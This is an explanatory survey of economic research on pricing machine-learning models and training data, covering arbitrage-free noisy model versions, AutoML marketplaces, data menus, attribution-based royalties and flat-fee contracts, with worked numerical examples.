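*Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (Chen, Koutris and Kumar, 2018) proposes selling models instead of data. A broker trains the best model it can on the seller's dataset once, then makes cheaper versions by adding random noise to the model's coefficients. More noise means a larger error and a lower price. The broker publishes a curve of prices and errors, and a buyer can pick a point on it, name the most it will pay, or name the largest error it will accept.

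The problem with selling noisy versions is that buyers can average out some of the noise. Suppose a coefficient in the best model is 10, and a buyer gets two noisy copies in which it is 10.9 and 9.3. The average is 10.1, which is closer to 10 than either copy. A buyer might therefore get a good model for less than its listed price by averaging two cheap ones. Chen and colleagues call this arbitrage.

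To prevent this, the broker can set prices by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the noise. When a buyer averages two versions and weights each by its precision, the precisions add up, so versions with precision 1 and 2 combine into one with precision 3. Chen and colleagues prove that a price curve is safe from arbitrage if and only if the price never falls as precision rises and no version costs more than the total price of versions whose precisions add up to its own. Doubling the precision can therefore at most double the price.

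In their example, there are four equally large groups of buyers, and each group wants one version. The table assumes one buyer per group.

| Precision | Most its buyer will pay | Cheapest way to get it if each price equals that maximum | Best price without arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| 3 | $280 | $250 (versions 1 and 2) | $250 |
| 4 | $350 | $300 (version 2 twice) | $300 |

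In this example, the menu of prices in the last column brings in $800. A single price for every version would bring in at most $560, from two buyers paying $280 each.

Finding the best safe prices takes too long when there are many versions, so Chen and colleagues use a stricter condition: the price per unit of precision never rises as precision increases. Their method is fast and always earns at least half of the best possible revenue. In the example, it earns $775.

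The researchers tested the approach with linear and logistic regression on six datasets, making 2,000 noisy copies at each noise level. The average error fell steadily as the noise decreased, as the theory requires. Their prices brought in up to 81 times as much revenue as simpler schemes, but the buyers were simulated, and the researchers chose how much those buyers would pay.

The theorem assumes that the broker adds fresh noise for every sale. The broker could also avoid the averaging problem by making each cheaper version from the next better one, with more noise added. A buyer with both would then learn nothing more from the cheaper one, so averaging them wouldn't help.

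That wouldn't stop buyers from settling for a cheaper version. Chen and colleagues leave this out because they assume that the buyer that wants precision 4 considers only that version. If that buyer valued precision 3 at $340, it would gain more by buying precision 3 for $250 than precision 4 for $300.

*Dealer* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the protection against arbitrage but chooses the noise to protect the people in the data. It does this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. The broker pays each data owner according to the owner's Shapley value and how much the owner minds losing privacy.

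### Charging for the score a model reaches

Noisy versions are priced by the quality of the seller's model, which is a poor guide to how much the model would help a buyer who already has data. *Optimal Pricing for Data-Augmented AutoML Marketplaces* (Han, Light and colleagues, 2023) describes a marketplace that starts from the buyer's data. AutoML services, such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker, search automatically for a model that fits a customer's data and charge for the computing time, whether or not the model is useful. The paper's marketplace also searches a pool of outside datasets for columns to add to the customer's table, and charges mainly for the result.

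The platform publishes a price for every possible score before the search starts. During the search, it shows the buyer the latest model's score at regular intervals, for example every five minutes. The buyer can stop at any time and either buy one of the models found so far or leave without one. The buyer pays a small charge for the search in either case.

Han and colleagues account for buyers who might settle for a cheaper version. Suppose retailer X would pay $10,000 for a model that scores 90% and $4,000 for one that scores 80%. Retailer Y would pay $4,000 for the 90% model and $3,000 for the 80% model.

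| What the platform offers | X pays | Y pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% model for $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 90% model for $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 90% model for $9,000, 80% model for $3,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |

If the platform offers the menu, it can't charge X more than $9,000, because X could gain $1,000 by buying the 80% model instead.

Now suppose X would pay $7,500 for the 80% model. To keep X from choosing it, the platform would have to cut the price of the 90% model to $5,500, and the menu would earn only $8,500. The platform would earn more by selling the 90% model alone for $10,000. In this example, the menu earns more than selling the 90% model alone only if X loses a larger share of its value than Y does when quality drops.

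Han and colleagues built a version of the marketplace with 69,000 datasets from New York City's open data and tested it on 1,000 prediction tasks, such as forecasting schools' test results. On classification tasks, its average score was above 0.85, compared with just over 0.7 for the next-best search method and about 0.55 for an ordinary AutoML search without outside data. Most tasks needed fewer than ten added columns or groups of columns.

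A separate test of the prices used the school data and 20 types of simulated buyer. The best price curve collected about 85% of what buyers would have gained if every model had been free. Three simpler pricing methods collected less than 80%. The curve collected a smaller share, though still more than half, when buyers could choose only from a random selection of models.

To calculate the curve, the platform has to know what buyers are willing to pay. Han and colleagues show that it can learn this by observing when buyers stop searching. But their simulations used only five types of buyer and at least 1,000 rounds of 10 to 100 buyers each, which is far more buyers than a news archive has.

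The price depends only on the model's final score, although it is described as reflecting the improvement in the model. A buyer whose own data gives 88% pays as much for a 90% model as one whose data gives 60%. The first buyer will usually refuse, so the marketplace loses a sale it might have made with a price based on uplift. A buyer could also lower its bill by scrambling some of the test answers it submits, as in the 2019 marketplace, but this would make the search less reliable.

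### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose instead that the seller offers data, which each buyer can combine with its own data however it likes. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) shows that this freedom can make a menu worthless. The example below is from the paper's November 2026 revision.

AI providers use safety classifiers to check a chatbot's responses before users see them. In this example, half of the responses are safe and half are harmful. Provider A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and lets through 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Provider B's wrongly flags 16 and lets through 44, so both are right 70% of the time. Provider C's classifier is less accurate.

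The seller can't see any provider's data, but it knows how common each type is. It can supply data that corrects all the mistakes or only some of them. If the providers combined the data with their own exactly as recommended, the seller's best menu would have three offers. Prices are in units of accuracy, so a provider would pay 0.30 to get 30 percentage points more responses right.

| Offer | Wrongly flagged safe responses it corrects | Missed harmful responses it corrects | Price | Intended buyer | Share of providers |
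|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at A | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A | 2.5% |
| Aimed at B | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B | 37.5% |
| Full dataset | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C | 60% |

The average revenue per provider would be 0.31. The full dataset is worth 0.30 to both A and B. The offer aimed at B is worth 0.264 to B but only 0.255 to A, because B misses more harmful responses than A does, so A wouldn't buy it at 0.26. By aiming offers at different kinds of mistakes, the seller can charge different prices to providers with equally accurate classifiers.

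Providers are advised to follow the data when it gives a clear answer and otherwise to trust their own classifiers. A does better by buying the offer aimed at B and ignoring its own classifier. That offer identifies every harmful response, so A can allow everything else and get every response right. After paying 0.26, it has 0.74, compared with 0.70 if it buys the offer intended for it.

Huang and colleagues call this a double deviation, because A buys an offer meant for somebody else and also combines the data differently than the seller planned. Neither change would help A by itself. In the second change, which they describe as retuning, A sets its classifier to allow everything. This lowers its accuracy to 50%, but its only remaining errors are missed harmful responses, all of which the new data corrects.

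B and C can do the same. If the seller put all three offers on sale, all three providers would buy the one at 0.26. The seller earns more by withdrawing the partial offers and selling the full dataset to all three for 0.30 each. This is the most it can earn, although the dataset is worth at least 0.35 to C.

### When one price is best

Huang and colleagues also prove that one price is best in a much wider range of markets. Their proof uses the fact that a provider with a better classifier can always imitate one with a worse classifier by ignoring or scrambling some of its predictions. So under any menu, the provider with the better classifier must end up at least as well off after paying. They call this Blackwell monotonicity, after the statistician David Blackwell, who in the 1950s studied when one source of information is better than another.

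A useless classifier, such as one that allows everything or one that flags everything, is right half the time. Providers with such classifiers can imitate one another, so they must all end up equally well off. If a menu leaves them with 0.70 after paying, every other provider must also end up with at least 0.70, because it could imitate them too. A provider that starts at 0.65 therefore has to gain at least 0.05, while A, which starts at 0.70, doesn't have to gain anything.

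A single price of 0.30 for the full dataset gives the providers these gains. Providers with useless classifiers go from 0.50 to 0.70, the provider at 0.65 also goes to 0.70, and A breaks even. Any other menu that leaves the providers with useless classifiers at 0.70 leaves everyone else with at least as much as this price does.

Leaving buyers with less usually means more revenue, but not always, because a buyer may also gain less when it buys less. Huang and colleagues therefore need a condition on how providers are spread across the market:

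3f(x) + x · ∇f(x) ≥ 0

Here x is a provider's pair of error rates (the share of all responses that it wrongly flags and the share that it wrongly lets through), f(x) is how common providers with that pair are, and ∇f(x) is how quickly f changes as the error rates change. If both error rates double, the condition allows providers to become at most eight times rarer.

The condition holds easily when all pairs of error rates are equally common, but it may fail when nearly everyone has an excellent classifier. For example, if providers become exponentially rarer as errors increase, the condition holds only if those with useless classifiers are at least 5% as common as those with almost perfect ones. When the condition fails, one price may still be best, and Huang and colleagues give a more complicated test that determines whether it is.

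The result also holds for classifiers with many categories, provided that the buyers' datasets share the same clean part and differ in how errors got into the rest. For example, one buyer's labels might come partly from careless annotators, while some of another's might be just "dog" where the task needs the breed.

The model leaves out several things that matter in real data sales:

- There is one seller. If another seller had similar data, competition would push the price down, as it did with the two archives in the previous section.
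- Data costs nothing to supply. A company that pays annotators for every label would save money by selling A a smaller set, which makes a menu more attractive.
- Buyers aren't rivals, so nobody would pay extra to keep the data from a competitor.
- Every buyer puts the same value on a point of accuracy. In practice, a point is probably worth much more to a company with a billion users than to a start-up.
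- The full dataset removes every error, which no news archive could do.

The best pricing also depends on how buyers are distributed. In slides from an earlier stage of the project, Huang and colleagues considered providers whose two error rates lie on a straight line, so one rate determines the other. A two-tier menu was best in that market. The newer theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes providers are spread over every combination of the two rates.

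### When tailored offers work

The timing of the sale also matters. Huang and colleagues compare their result with a 2018 model by Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin, in which a lender buys a credit report on one loan applicant. The lender has already formed a view of the applicant, so it has no classifier left to retune. In that model, the best menu offers the full report and at most one partial version. By contrast, a lender that buys thousands of old loan records to train a scoring model can still decide how to combine them with its own records.

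The same reasoning may apply to AI developers. Grounding is closer to the credit report than training is, because each document helps with one question at a time. If so, publishers would have more to gain from offering several versions for grounding than for training, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which tailoring works perfectly. Buyers differ in which cases they want to predict, and the seller can make data that helps predict only one kind of case. Suppose a regression model has two unknown coefficients, and a buyer needs to know their sum. The seller has two noisy records, one measuring the first coefficient plus three times the second, and the other measuring three times the first plus the second.

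If the seller averages the two records, the result measures twice the sum of the coefficients. This reduces the variance of the buyer's prediction from 2 to 2/17, the same reduction as buying both records. If the seller subtracts one record from the other, the result measures only the difference between the coefficients, and the buyer's variance stays at 2. The seller can therefore sell the average to this buyer and the subtracted record to a buyer who needs the difference. Neither can use the other's data, so neither gains by pretending to be the other.

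Ai and colleagues prove that a seller that can produce any data to order can charge every buyer the full value of its data. The seller can also calculate that value without revealing the data, because the value depends on which cases the data covers, not on the results.

A seller limited to data it has already collected may earn less, by at most the logarithm of the collection's condition number. That number is large when the collection covers some kinds of cases much better than others. Ai and colleagues measure value as information gained, so this limit is an amount of information rather than money. They also warn that sellers with this much power may need regulating.

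These results are for linear regression, where a seller can combine records arithmetically. A publisher can't average two news articles into something that only one developer can use. It could offer different topics to different developers, but a general-purpose chatbot needs most topics.

Zhao (2024), in *Tailoring Data for Profit*, reaches a similar conclusion for sellers that can make their data depend on what the buyer already has. In the safety example, the seller might give A a list of the responses that A's classifier gets wrong. A could reverse those decisions and get everything right. B can't see A's predictions, so the list would be almost useless to it, and the seller could charge A the full 0.30. Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that errors in the seller's data are independent of errors in the buyer's data.

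To write such a list, the seller would need to know exactly which responses A's classifier gets wrong. A developer has little reason to reveal that, although a seller could learn about some of a public chatbot's weaknesses by asking it questions.

### What this means for pricing by uplift

Much like the safety providers, a developer training a language model can decide how much weight to give the new data, which parts to leave out and how often to repeat the rest. If a publisher designs a cheap partial archive for small developers, large ones may therefore find a good use for it too.

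To set a single price, a seller still needs to know how uplift varies among developers, though not which developer has which uplift. Suppose an archive is worth the following amounts to ten developers, in millions of dollars: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12.

| Price | Developers that buy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $4m | 8 | $32m |
| $5m | 7 | $35m |
| $6m | 5 | $30m |
| $6.1m (the average value) | 4 | $24.4m |
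| $7m | 4 | $28m |

The best price is $5m. A seller that knew only the average would probably charge too much, and in this example it would earn about 30% less than it could have.

Even the best single price is only loosely tied to uplift. Developers whose uplift is worth $5m and $12m pay the same, and three developers don't get the archive, even though copying it for them would cost nothing. If the seller knew each developer's uplift and could charge accordingly, it could earn up to $61m, and all ten would get the archive. But as in the fairshare market, the developers that gain the most would have a reason to hide their test results.

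## Sharing model revenue in proportion to attributed contribution

A publisher that posts one price earns the same from a developer that gains $12m as from one that gains $5m. A royalty rises with what the developer earns, and neither side has to forecast the uplift before signing. But someone still has to work out how much of the revenue came from each owner's data, and most proposals use an attribution score for this.

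### Valuing data by the outputs it makes likely

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, start from something a user has paid for, such as a generated picture. They measure how likely a model would have been to generate the same picture if it had trained on only some of the owners' data. The value of a group of owners S is:

value(S) = log₂ [ p_S(x) / p₀(x) ]

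Here x is the picture, p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on the group's data would generate it, and p₀(x) is the same probability for a baseline model trained only on public-domain material. The value is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio of p_S(x) to p₀(x). Loss is also a logarithm of a probability, so the value is how much the group's data reduces the loss on that one picture.

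Wang and colleagues then calculate each owner's Shapley value, φ, and turn it into a share of the royalties:

share of owner i = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ)

They replace any negative φ with zero. Suppose a user generates a picture, and two painters, A and B, own data.

| Data added to the baseline | Probability of the picture, compared with the baseline | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | the same | 0 bits |
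| A | 64 times as high | 6 bits |
| B | 4 times as high | 2 bits |
| A and B | 128 times as high | 7 bits |

A adds 6 bits if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5.5. B adds 2 bits if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. A therefore gets 79% of the royalties and B gets 21%. If the user pays $1 and the developer passes on 40 cents, A receives about 31 cents and B about 9.

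The researchers tested this with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They treated Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the four copyright owners. They trained a baseline on the other artists in WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four painters' work. They repeated the test with FlickrLogo-27, a set of logo images, using Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google as the owners. The largest share went to the painter or brand that the generated image most resembled. When a prompt asked for a blend of several painters' styles, the shares were spread among those painters.

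A test on text gave similar results. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of full medical papers also scored well. Proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them not in English, had a negative value.

These results show that the method picks the same owner a person would, but they don't establish that 79% is more accurate than 60%, because nobody knows the correct figure. The baseline model, Stable Diffusion, had also already trained on a huge set of captioned web images that almost certainly included Van Gogh's paintings and Starbucks logos, so the four owners' data probably added less than it would have to a model that had never seen such images.

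A more serious problem appeared when Wang and colleagues asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four owners. The shares came out nearly equal, which they consider a good result because no owner was favoured. But the shares always add up to 100%, however little the data contributed, so Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google would each collect about a quarter of the royalties on a picture of another company's logo. In the text experiment, every collection except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value for a set of mathematics questions, so Wikipedia would have received nearly all the money.

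A developer could fix this by making the total royalty depend on the number of bits, so that it paid little when the owners' data had added little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that converting the Shapley value into ratios removes one of its main justifications, which is that the parts add up to the whole.

### Cost and padding

Computing exact Shapley values requires a separate model for every combination of owners, or 1,024 models for ten owners. The developer can reuse these models to score any number of outputs, but has to train them again for each new release.

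For a service that generates millions of pictures a day, Wang and colleagues suggest scoring a random sample and applying the average shares to the day's revenue. This works if the price of a picture is unrelated to whose data it draws on. If film studios pay $10 a picture and mostly want A's style, while hobbyists pay 10 cents and mostly want B's, the simple average underpays A. The developer could correct this by weighting each picture by its price.

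Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few owners, each with enough data to make a clear difference. An individual illustrator would have to join through an agency or a collecting society, which licenses works for many owners and divides the money.

Sharing revenue in proportion to attributed contribution assumes that owners are honest. As in the markets described earlier, owners could gain by listing copies or splitting their data. They could also pad their collections with material they don't own. One of the text experiments shows how much padding might raise an owner's value. An owner with only the European Parliament's proceedings had a negative value for the medical abstract, but its value rose sharply when its collection also included legal and medical text. An honest owner of a broad catalogue deserves that increase, but a dishonest one could get it by adding free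 medical text.

Owners could also manipulate the outputs. If users pay a fixed subscription for unlimited pictures, a painter could generate thousands in her own style at no extra cost and draw royalties away from the other owners.

### What the developer keeps

So far, the developer has chosen how much revenue to pass on. Wang and colleagues also propose calculating that figure by treating the developer as one more contributor, without which the data is worth nothing. In the example of the two painters, the seven bits then divide like this:

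| | Shapley value | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3.67 bits | 52% |
| A | 2.67 bits | 38% |
| B | 0.67 bits | 10% |

In their tests on a Van Gogh-style painting and a Sprite-style logo, the developer's share was much higher than that of any data owner.

The developer gets half if the owners' data doesn't overlap, and more if it does. In the earlier example of 1,000 books on 100 topics, any one of the ten books on a topic is as good as all ten. The developer would keep 91% of the value, because it needs only one book per topic and no book produces any of that value without the developer. The authors would share the remaining 9%, or about $900 each if the collection is worth $10m. If one organisation owned all the books, it would get 50%. Treating the developer as a contributor therefore gives owners even more reason to license together.

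The calculation ignores what the developer spends on computing, as well as each side's outside option.

### A flat fee, a royalty or both

Some of the researchers behind fairshare pricing have studied a contract that combines a flat fee with a royalty. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, consider a music generator that licenses whole catalogues from musicians or record labels. Each creator receives:

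payment = flat fee + royalty rate × attribution score × platform's revenue

The royalty rate applies to the revenue attributed to the catalogue, which is much smaller than the platform's total revenue. If the platform earns $10m and the score attributes 1% of it to the catalogue, the attributed revenue is $100,000. A 30% royalty then pays $30,000 on top of the flat fee.

The score is only an estimate of what the catalogue really contributed. Zhang and colleagues call the quality of that estimate its informativeness:

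informativeness = covariance of the score and the true contribution ÷ variance of the score

Informativeness is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. With an informativeness of 0.6, a catalogue that scores 10 points above its usual level has, on average, contributed 6 points more than usual. An informativeness of 1 means that a change in the score predicts an equal change in contribution, and 0 means that it predicts no change. If the score is the true contribution plus random noise, the informativeness is 0.5 when the noise has the same variance as the contribution.

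A royalty based on a noisy score makes a creator's income unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues assume that a creator values an uncertain payment at its average, minus half of its variance times a number called risk aversion. They then derive a benchmark:

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

For a creator with a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is 30% when informativeness is 0.6 and 5% when it is 0.1. The flat fee makes up the rest of the pay the creator requires to sign.

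Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform that cared only about profit would depart from the benchmark and pay a flat fee with no royalty. Suppose a royalty pays a musician either nothing or $20,000, with equal chances, and the musician would accept a guaranteed $8,000 instead. The royalty costs the platform $10,000 on average, so paying the flat fee saves it $2,000. Combining a smaller royalty with a flat fee also costs more than paying only a flat fee, but the difference is smaller.

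The benchmark therefore applies only if the platform, an auditor or a regulator wants pay to follow contribution for its own sake, and it depends on how much they want this, which the formula doesn't show. The musician in the example has a risk aversion of 0.4 if we count money in units of $10,000, and 0.00004 if we count it in dollars. With an informativeness of 0.1, the formula gives a royalty rate of 25% in the first case and the maximum of 100% in the second. A risk aversion of 2 makes sense only as a ratio of how much the creator dislikes uncertainty to how much the designer values accurate pay, and no experiment on attribution can determine the latter.

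### How informative the scores are

Zhang and colleagues measured informativeness on two kinds of music model. For audio, they fine-tuned the open model Stable Audio Open on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They measured an artist's true contribution to each of 200 generated clips by how much the loss on that clip rose when the artist's catalogue was left out. The loss rose in 97.6% of cases, as expected.

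They compared these figures with estimates from two attribution methods that don't require retraining. EKFAC is an influence function with an approximate curvature correction, and D-TRAK compares compressed versions of the gradients.

| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Typical size of the score relative to the true contribution | about 8,000 times | about 5 times |
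| Artists whose scores had the wrong sign | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists whose true signal was stronger than the noise | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Gain over having no attribution, as a share of the gain from perfect attribution | 10.6% | 9.8% |

A rank correlation of 0.05 means the scores were barely better than chance at ordering the artists by their contribution to a clip. A wrong sign means an artist tended to score higher on clips to which they had contributed less. Some of the wrong signs could be due to chance, because 200 clips were too few to establish a correlation in either direction for most artists.

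The two methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores were on very different scales. A platform that paid royalties on the raw scores could pay about 1,500 times as much by choosing EKFAC. To rescale the scores, it would need the true contributions, and it would have to retrain the model to get them. After retraining, it could base payments on those contributions instead of the scores.

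The choice of attribution method can greatly change an artist's results. Under EKFAC, the scores of a classical artist with 31 tracks and the most consistent genre of any catalogue had the wrong sign. Under D-TRAK, what seems to be the same catalogue was the only one that qualified for a royalty-based contract, and only at a risk aversion of 1 or less.

The second experiment used a model that generates melodies and harmonies in symbolic notation instead of audio. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on music by 100 artists, generated 500 outputs and tested two other attribution methods, LoGra and TRAK. LoGra did clearly better than TRAK, but neither method's signal exceeded its noise for any artist.

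Zhang and colleagues conclude that flat fees are currently best for nearly everyone. In the audio experiment, the typical artist's signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. This gives an informativeness of about 0.05 and, at a risk aversion of 2, a benchmark royalty rate of 2.4%. They estimate that closing half the gap to perfect attribution would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

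Artists' contributions to a commercial music generator would probably be harder to measure. Each artist in these experiments supplied about a 22nd of the fine-tuning data, whereas a commercial model might learn from many thousands of artists. Large catalogues were easier to detect than small ones, so a major label might eventually qualify for a royalty that its individual artists could not. The experiments also define a catalogue's true contribution as its leave-one-out value, so even perfect attribution would underpay artists with similar styles.

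Competition between platforms may not improve the scores. In one version of the model, platforms bid for exclusive licences, and each creator signs with the platform whose scores are most informative. A platform that improves its scores without overtaking the leader gains nothing. This version also assumes that the platform and the creator share a benefit when pay matches contribution more closely. If neither would pay for that benefit, the platforms would offer flat fees and have no reason to improve their scores.

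### Who bears the risk

Suppose a developer offers a publisher either $2m or 2% of a model's revenue, which is equally likely to be $20m, $100m or $180m.

| Model's revenue | Flat fee | Royalty | Royalty if the score is half what it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $2m | $0.4m | $0.2m |
| $100m | $2m | $2m | $1m |
| $180m | $2m | $3.6m | $1.8m |

A developer that pays a flat fee bears the risk that the model fails. A royalty shifts part of that risk to the publisher, who also bears the risk that the attribution score is wrong. The main argument for flat fees is that a large developer can usually bear risk more easily than a musician or a local newspaper.

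Owners can reduce the risk of a wrong score by pooling their royalties. If 100 musicians each have royalties that typically miss the correct amount by 50%, and the errors are unrelated, their combined royalties typically miss by about 5%. But a pool that shares the money equally no longer pays musicians according to contribution. Pooling also doesn't reduce the risk that the model earns little, because low revenue affects every musician at once.

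Royalties have two advantages that the proof in favour of flat fees leaves out. A start-up that lacks the cash for a large fee can pay royalties out of revenue, and the two sides may be able to agree on a royalty even if they disagree about how much the model will earn. Suppose a start-up expects revenue of $10m and will pay at most $1m for a catalogue, while the label expects revenue of $100m and won't accept less than $3m. No flat fee suits both. A 5% royalty does, because the start-up expects to pay $0.5m and the label expects to receive $5m.

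A contract can also combine a flat fee with a royalty. Zhang and colleagues consider a record label so important that the platform has to bargain with it instead of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the label's catalogue would add $10m to the platform's earnings and the label could earn $4m without a deal, so a deal creates $6m to divide. The label gets $7m if the two sides split that evenly, and $4.6m if it gets only a tenth. The royalty rate is the same in both cases, and the flat fee makes up the difference. Better attribution would therefore change how much of the label's payment depended on its attribution score, but the total would still depend on bargaining power.

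A small creator has less to bargain with, and its position may get worse over time. In the model, a flat fee only has to match what the creator could earn without signing. That amount falls as other creators license their work, because the AI music improves and draws listeners away from the creator's own recordings. A musician who refuses to sign can therefore get a lower offer the next year.

### Which revenue counts

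A royalty needs a definition of revenue that both sides can check. The most detailed proposal comes from a task force of the CSPLA, the council that advises France's culture ministry on copyright. Its economics report, *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), splits the problem into three steps: finding the revenue, deciding what share should go to the cultural sector, and dividing that share among the works.

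One argument is that training a model earns nothing in itself, so the revenue to share is what companies earn when people use the model, including companies that build products on somebody else's model. To avoid counting the same money twice, the calculation has to follow each payment. Suppose a customer pays an app maker $100, and the app maker pays $30 of that to the developer of the underlying model. The two firms' revenues add up to $130, but the customer spent only $100, so a 2% royalty should total $2.

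Revenue doesn't count if it has too little to do with the works, just as a cinema doesn't owe film-makers a share of its popcorn sales. But a company that gives its chatbot away can't claim zero revenue if the works help attract its users. When nobody can determine the revenue, French law allows a lump sum, which Farchy and Blain say should still reflect how much the company uses the works.

They cite a Swiss study by the economist Ernst Fehr's consulting firm, which calculated what Google's search engine should pay the press:

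| Step | Figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from search | | CHF 1,000m |
| Searches related to news | 55% | CHF 550m |
| People who wouldn't have used the service without press content | 70% | CHF 385m |
| Share for the press | 40% | CHF 154m |

The third row resembles a marginal contribution, which the study estimated with an experiment. The 40% in the last row sets how the result is split between the two sides. At 20%, the press would get half as much, however good the experiment was. Farchy and Blain say both the method and its result are open to dispute.

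For AI, they propose basing the cultural sector's share on what a product visibly does. Providers of general-purpose models would pay a basic rate. Providers of specialised cultural products would pay more, and the highest rate would apply to those whose outputs compete with human work, such as an image generator that replaces illustrators. France's music collecting society already does something similar, charging a nightclub a higher percentage of its revenue than a hairdresser who plays background music.

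Farchy and Blain considered basing the price on how a company uses the data, because a dataset can be worth much more for fine-tuning than for general training. They rejected this because a company could buy an archive at the general-training price and then use it for fine-tuning, and the seller couldn't check.

Their scheme gives attribution only a small role in setting the total. For a general-purpose model, they conclude that measuring one catalogue's contribution could cost more than the money there is to share. They think attribution is more promising for specialised models trained on a limited number of known datasets, and most promising for dividing the money among owners once the total is fixed. Elia and Numerai also use measurement only to divide the money.

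Owners would still need to check how the revenue is divided. Farchy and Blain's example of Shapley values gives three image owners shares of 42.5%, 32.5% and 25%, but the figures they start from give 45%, 30% and 25%. They made a subtraction error and averaged the cases without the correct weights. On $1m of royalties, the first owner would lose $25,000 to the second. The error would be hard to spot in a statement that showed only the final shares, because they still add up to 100%.

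### Passing payments back to data owners

Ren, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *TripleWin*, describe a market in which the price of a model and the payments for its data depend on each other. A model's producer charges its buyers for the cost of the data plus a profit margin, and passes some of what the buyers pay back to the data owners:

model price = overhead + (1 + margin) × total paid to data owners

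payment to an owner = the owner's cost + Shapley share × revenue passed back ÷ (1 + margin)

The revenue passed back is a weighted sum of the prices buyers pay, with weights that add up to less than 1. Ren and colleagues prove that if the market keeps recalculating prices from these formulas, the prices always settle at the same values.

Suppose the overhead is $3 a sale, the margin is 10%, and two owners have costs of $0.20 and $0.30 and Shapley shares of 70% and 30%.

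| Sum of the weights | Model price | First owner gets | Second owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $8.88 | $3.59 | $1.75 |
| 0.8 | $17.75 | $9.24 | $4.17 |

The prices in the table come from the costs, the margin and the sum of the weights. How much the buyers value the model affects whether they accept, but it doesn't change any figure in the table. If they would pay $100, the price is still $8.88 or $17.75. Whoever chooses the weights therefore largely decides what the data owners earn.

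The data owners also don't benefit when the model sells well, as they would under a royalty that counted every sale. Ren and colleagues keep the weights below 1 so that several buyers count as roughly one sale, and the producer pays the owners once for each training run. In the first row, a producer with one buyer earns $8.88 and pays the owners $5.34, or 60% of its revenue. With ten buyers it earns $88.75 and still pays $5.34, or 6%.

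Ren and colleagues tested the design on simulated buyers and sellers, with Shapley shares estimated from eight standard machine-learning datasets. About 98% of possible trades went through, more than under any of the six other designs they tried. The owners' payments ranked in nearly the same order as their Shapley shares, with a rank correlation of 0.90, as expected from a formula that pays by Shapley share. Data sellers gained much less than the other two sides, with an average surplus over their costs of about $39 per simulated market, compared with $328 for buyers and $150 for producers.

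### Whether owners keep supplying good data

The case for flat fees assumes that the data already exists. Zhang and colleagues also consider creators who can improve their future work with more effort. A flat fee gives them no reason to make that effort, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. A royalty does, but a high royalty also exposes them to more risk, because better work raises the amount at stake. As the royalty rate rises, effort can therefore increase at first and then fall.

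The best royalty rate depends on how costly the risk is to the creator relative to the effort:

| Cost of risk relative to cost of effort | Best royalty rate |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 27% |

Zhang and colleagues use a ratio of about 0.02 in their illustration, so the best rate is about 98%, far above the benchmark's maximum of 38% for the same creators. The 98% comes from invented figures and assumes that the scores are correct on average, which the experiments on real models don't support. Even so, it suggests that old and new material need different contracts. A label could take a flat fee for its existing recordings, which no royalty can improve, and a royalty for recordings that its artists make later.

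Zhang and colleagues argue that when every creator is offered the same terms, musicians with distinctive styles are the first to leave if the offer is too low, because they tend to earn more elsewhere. They may also be the hardest to replace. If a reggae producer and a classical composer both leave, the platform loses both styles and the music it could have generated by combining them. This depends on distinctive catalogues complementing each other. Musicians with similar styles are more like the overlapping news archives, where losing one seller does the developer little harm.

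A royalty also gives creators who report their own scores a reason to manipulate them by smoothing, so that the scores vary less from month to month around the same average. The creators' income becomes steadier, but the flat fee still compensates them for the original risk. Zhang and colleagues prove that no contract of this form can discourage smoothing, because creators gain from it whenever the royalty rate is above zero. A statistical test would usually catch a creator who had removed 30% of the variation, but it would need about 50 reports, which is more than four years of monthly reporting.

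A platform that calculates the attribution scores itself has a reason to understate them, and creators can't reproduce them without access to the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an independent auditor or a collecting society could oversee the calculation.

Farchy and Blain argue that developers have their own interest in keeping human creators in business. They review experiments in which models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models produced worse and less varied results. Other studies they cite found that including enough human work in the training data can prevent this. A developer might therefore need new human work but not much from any particular creator.

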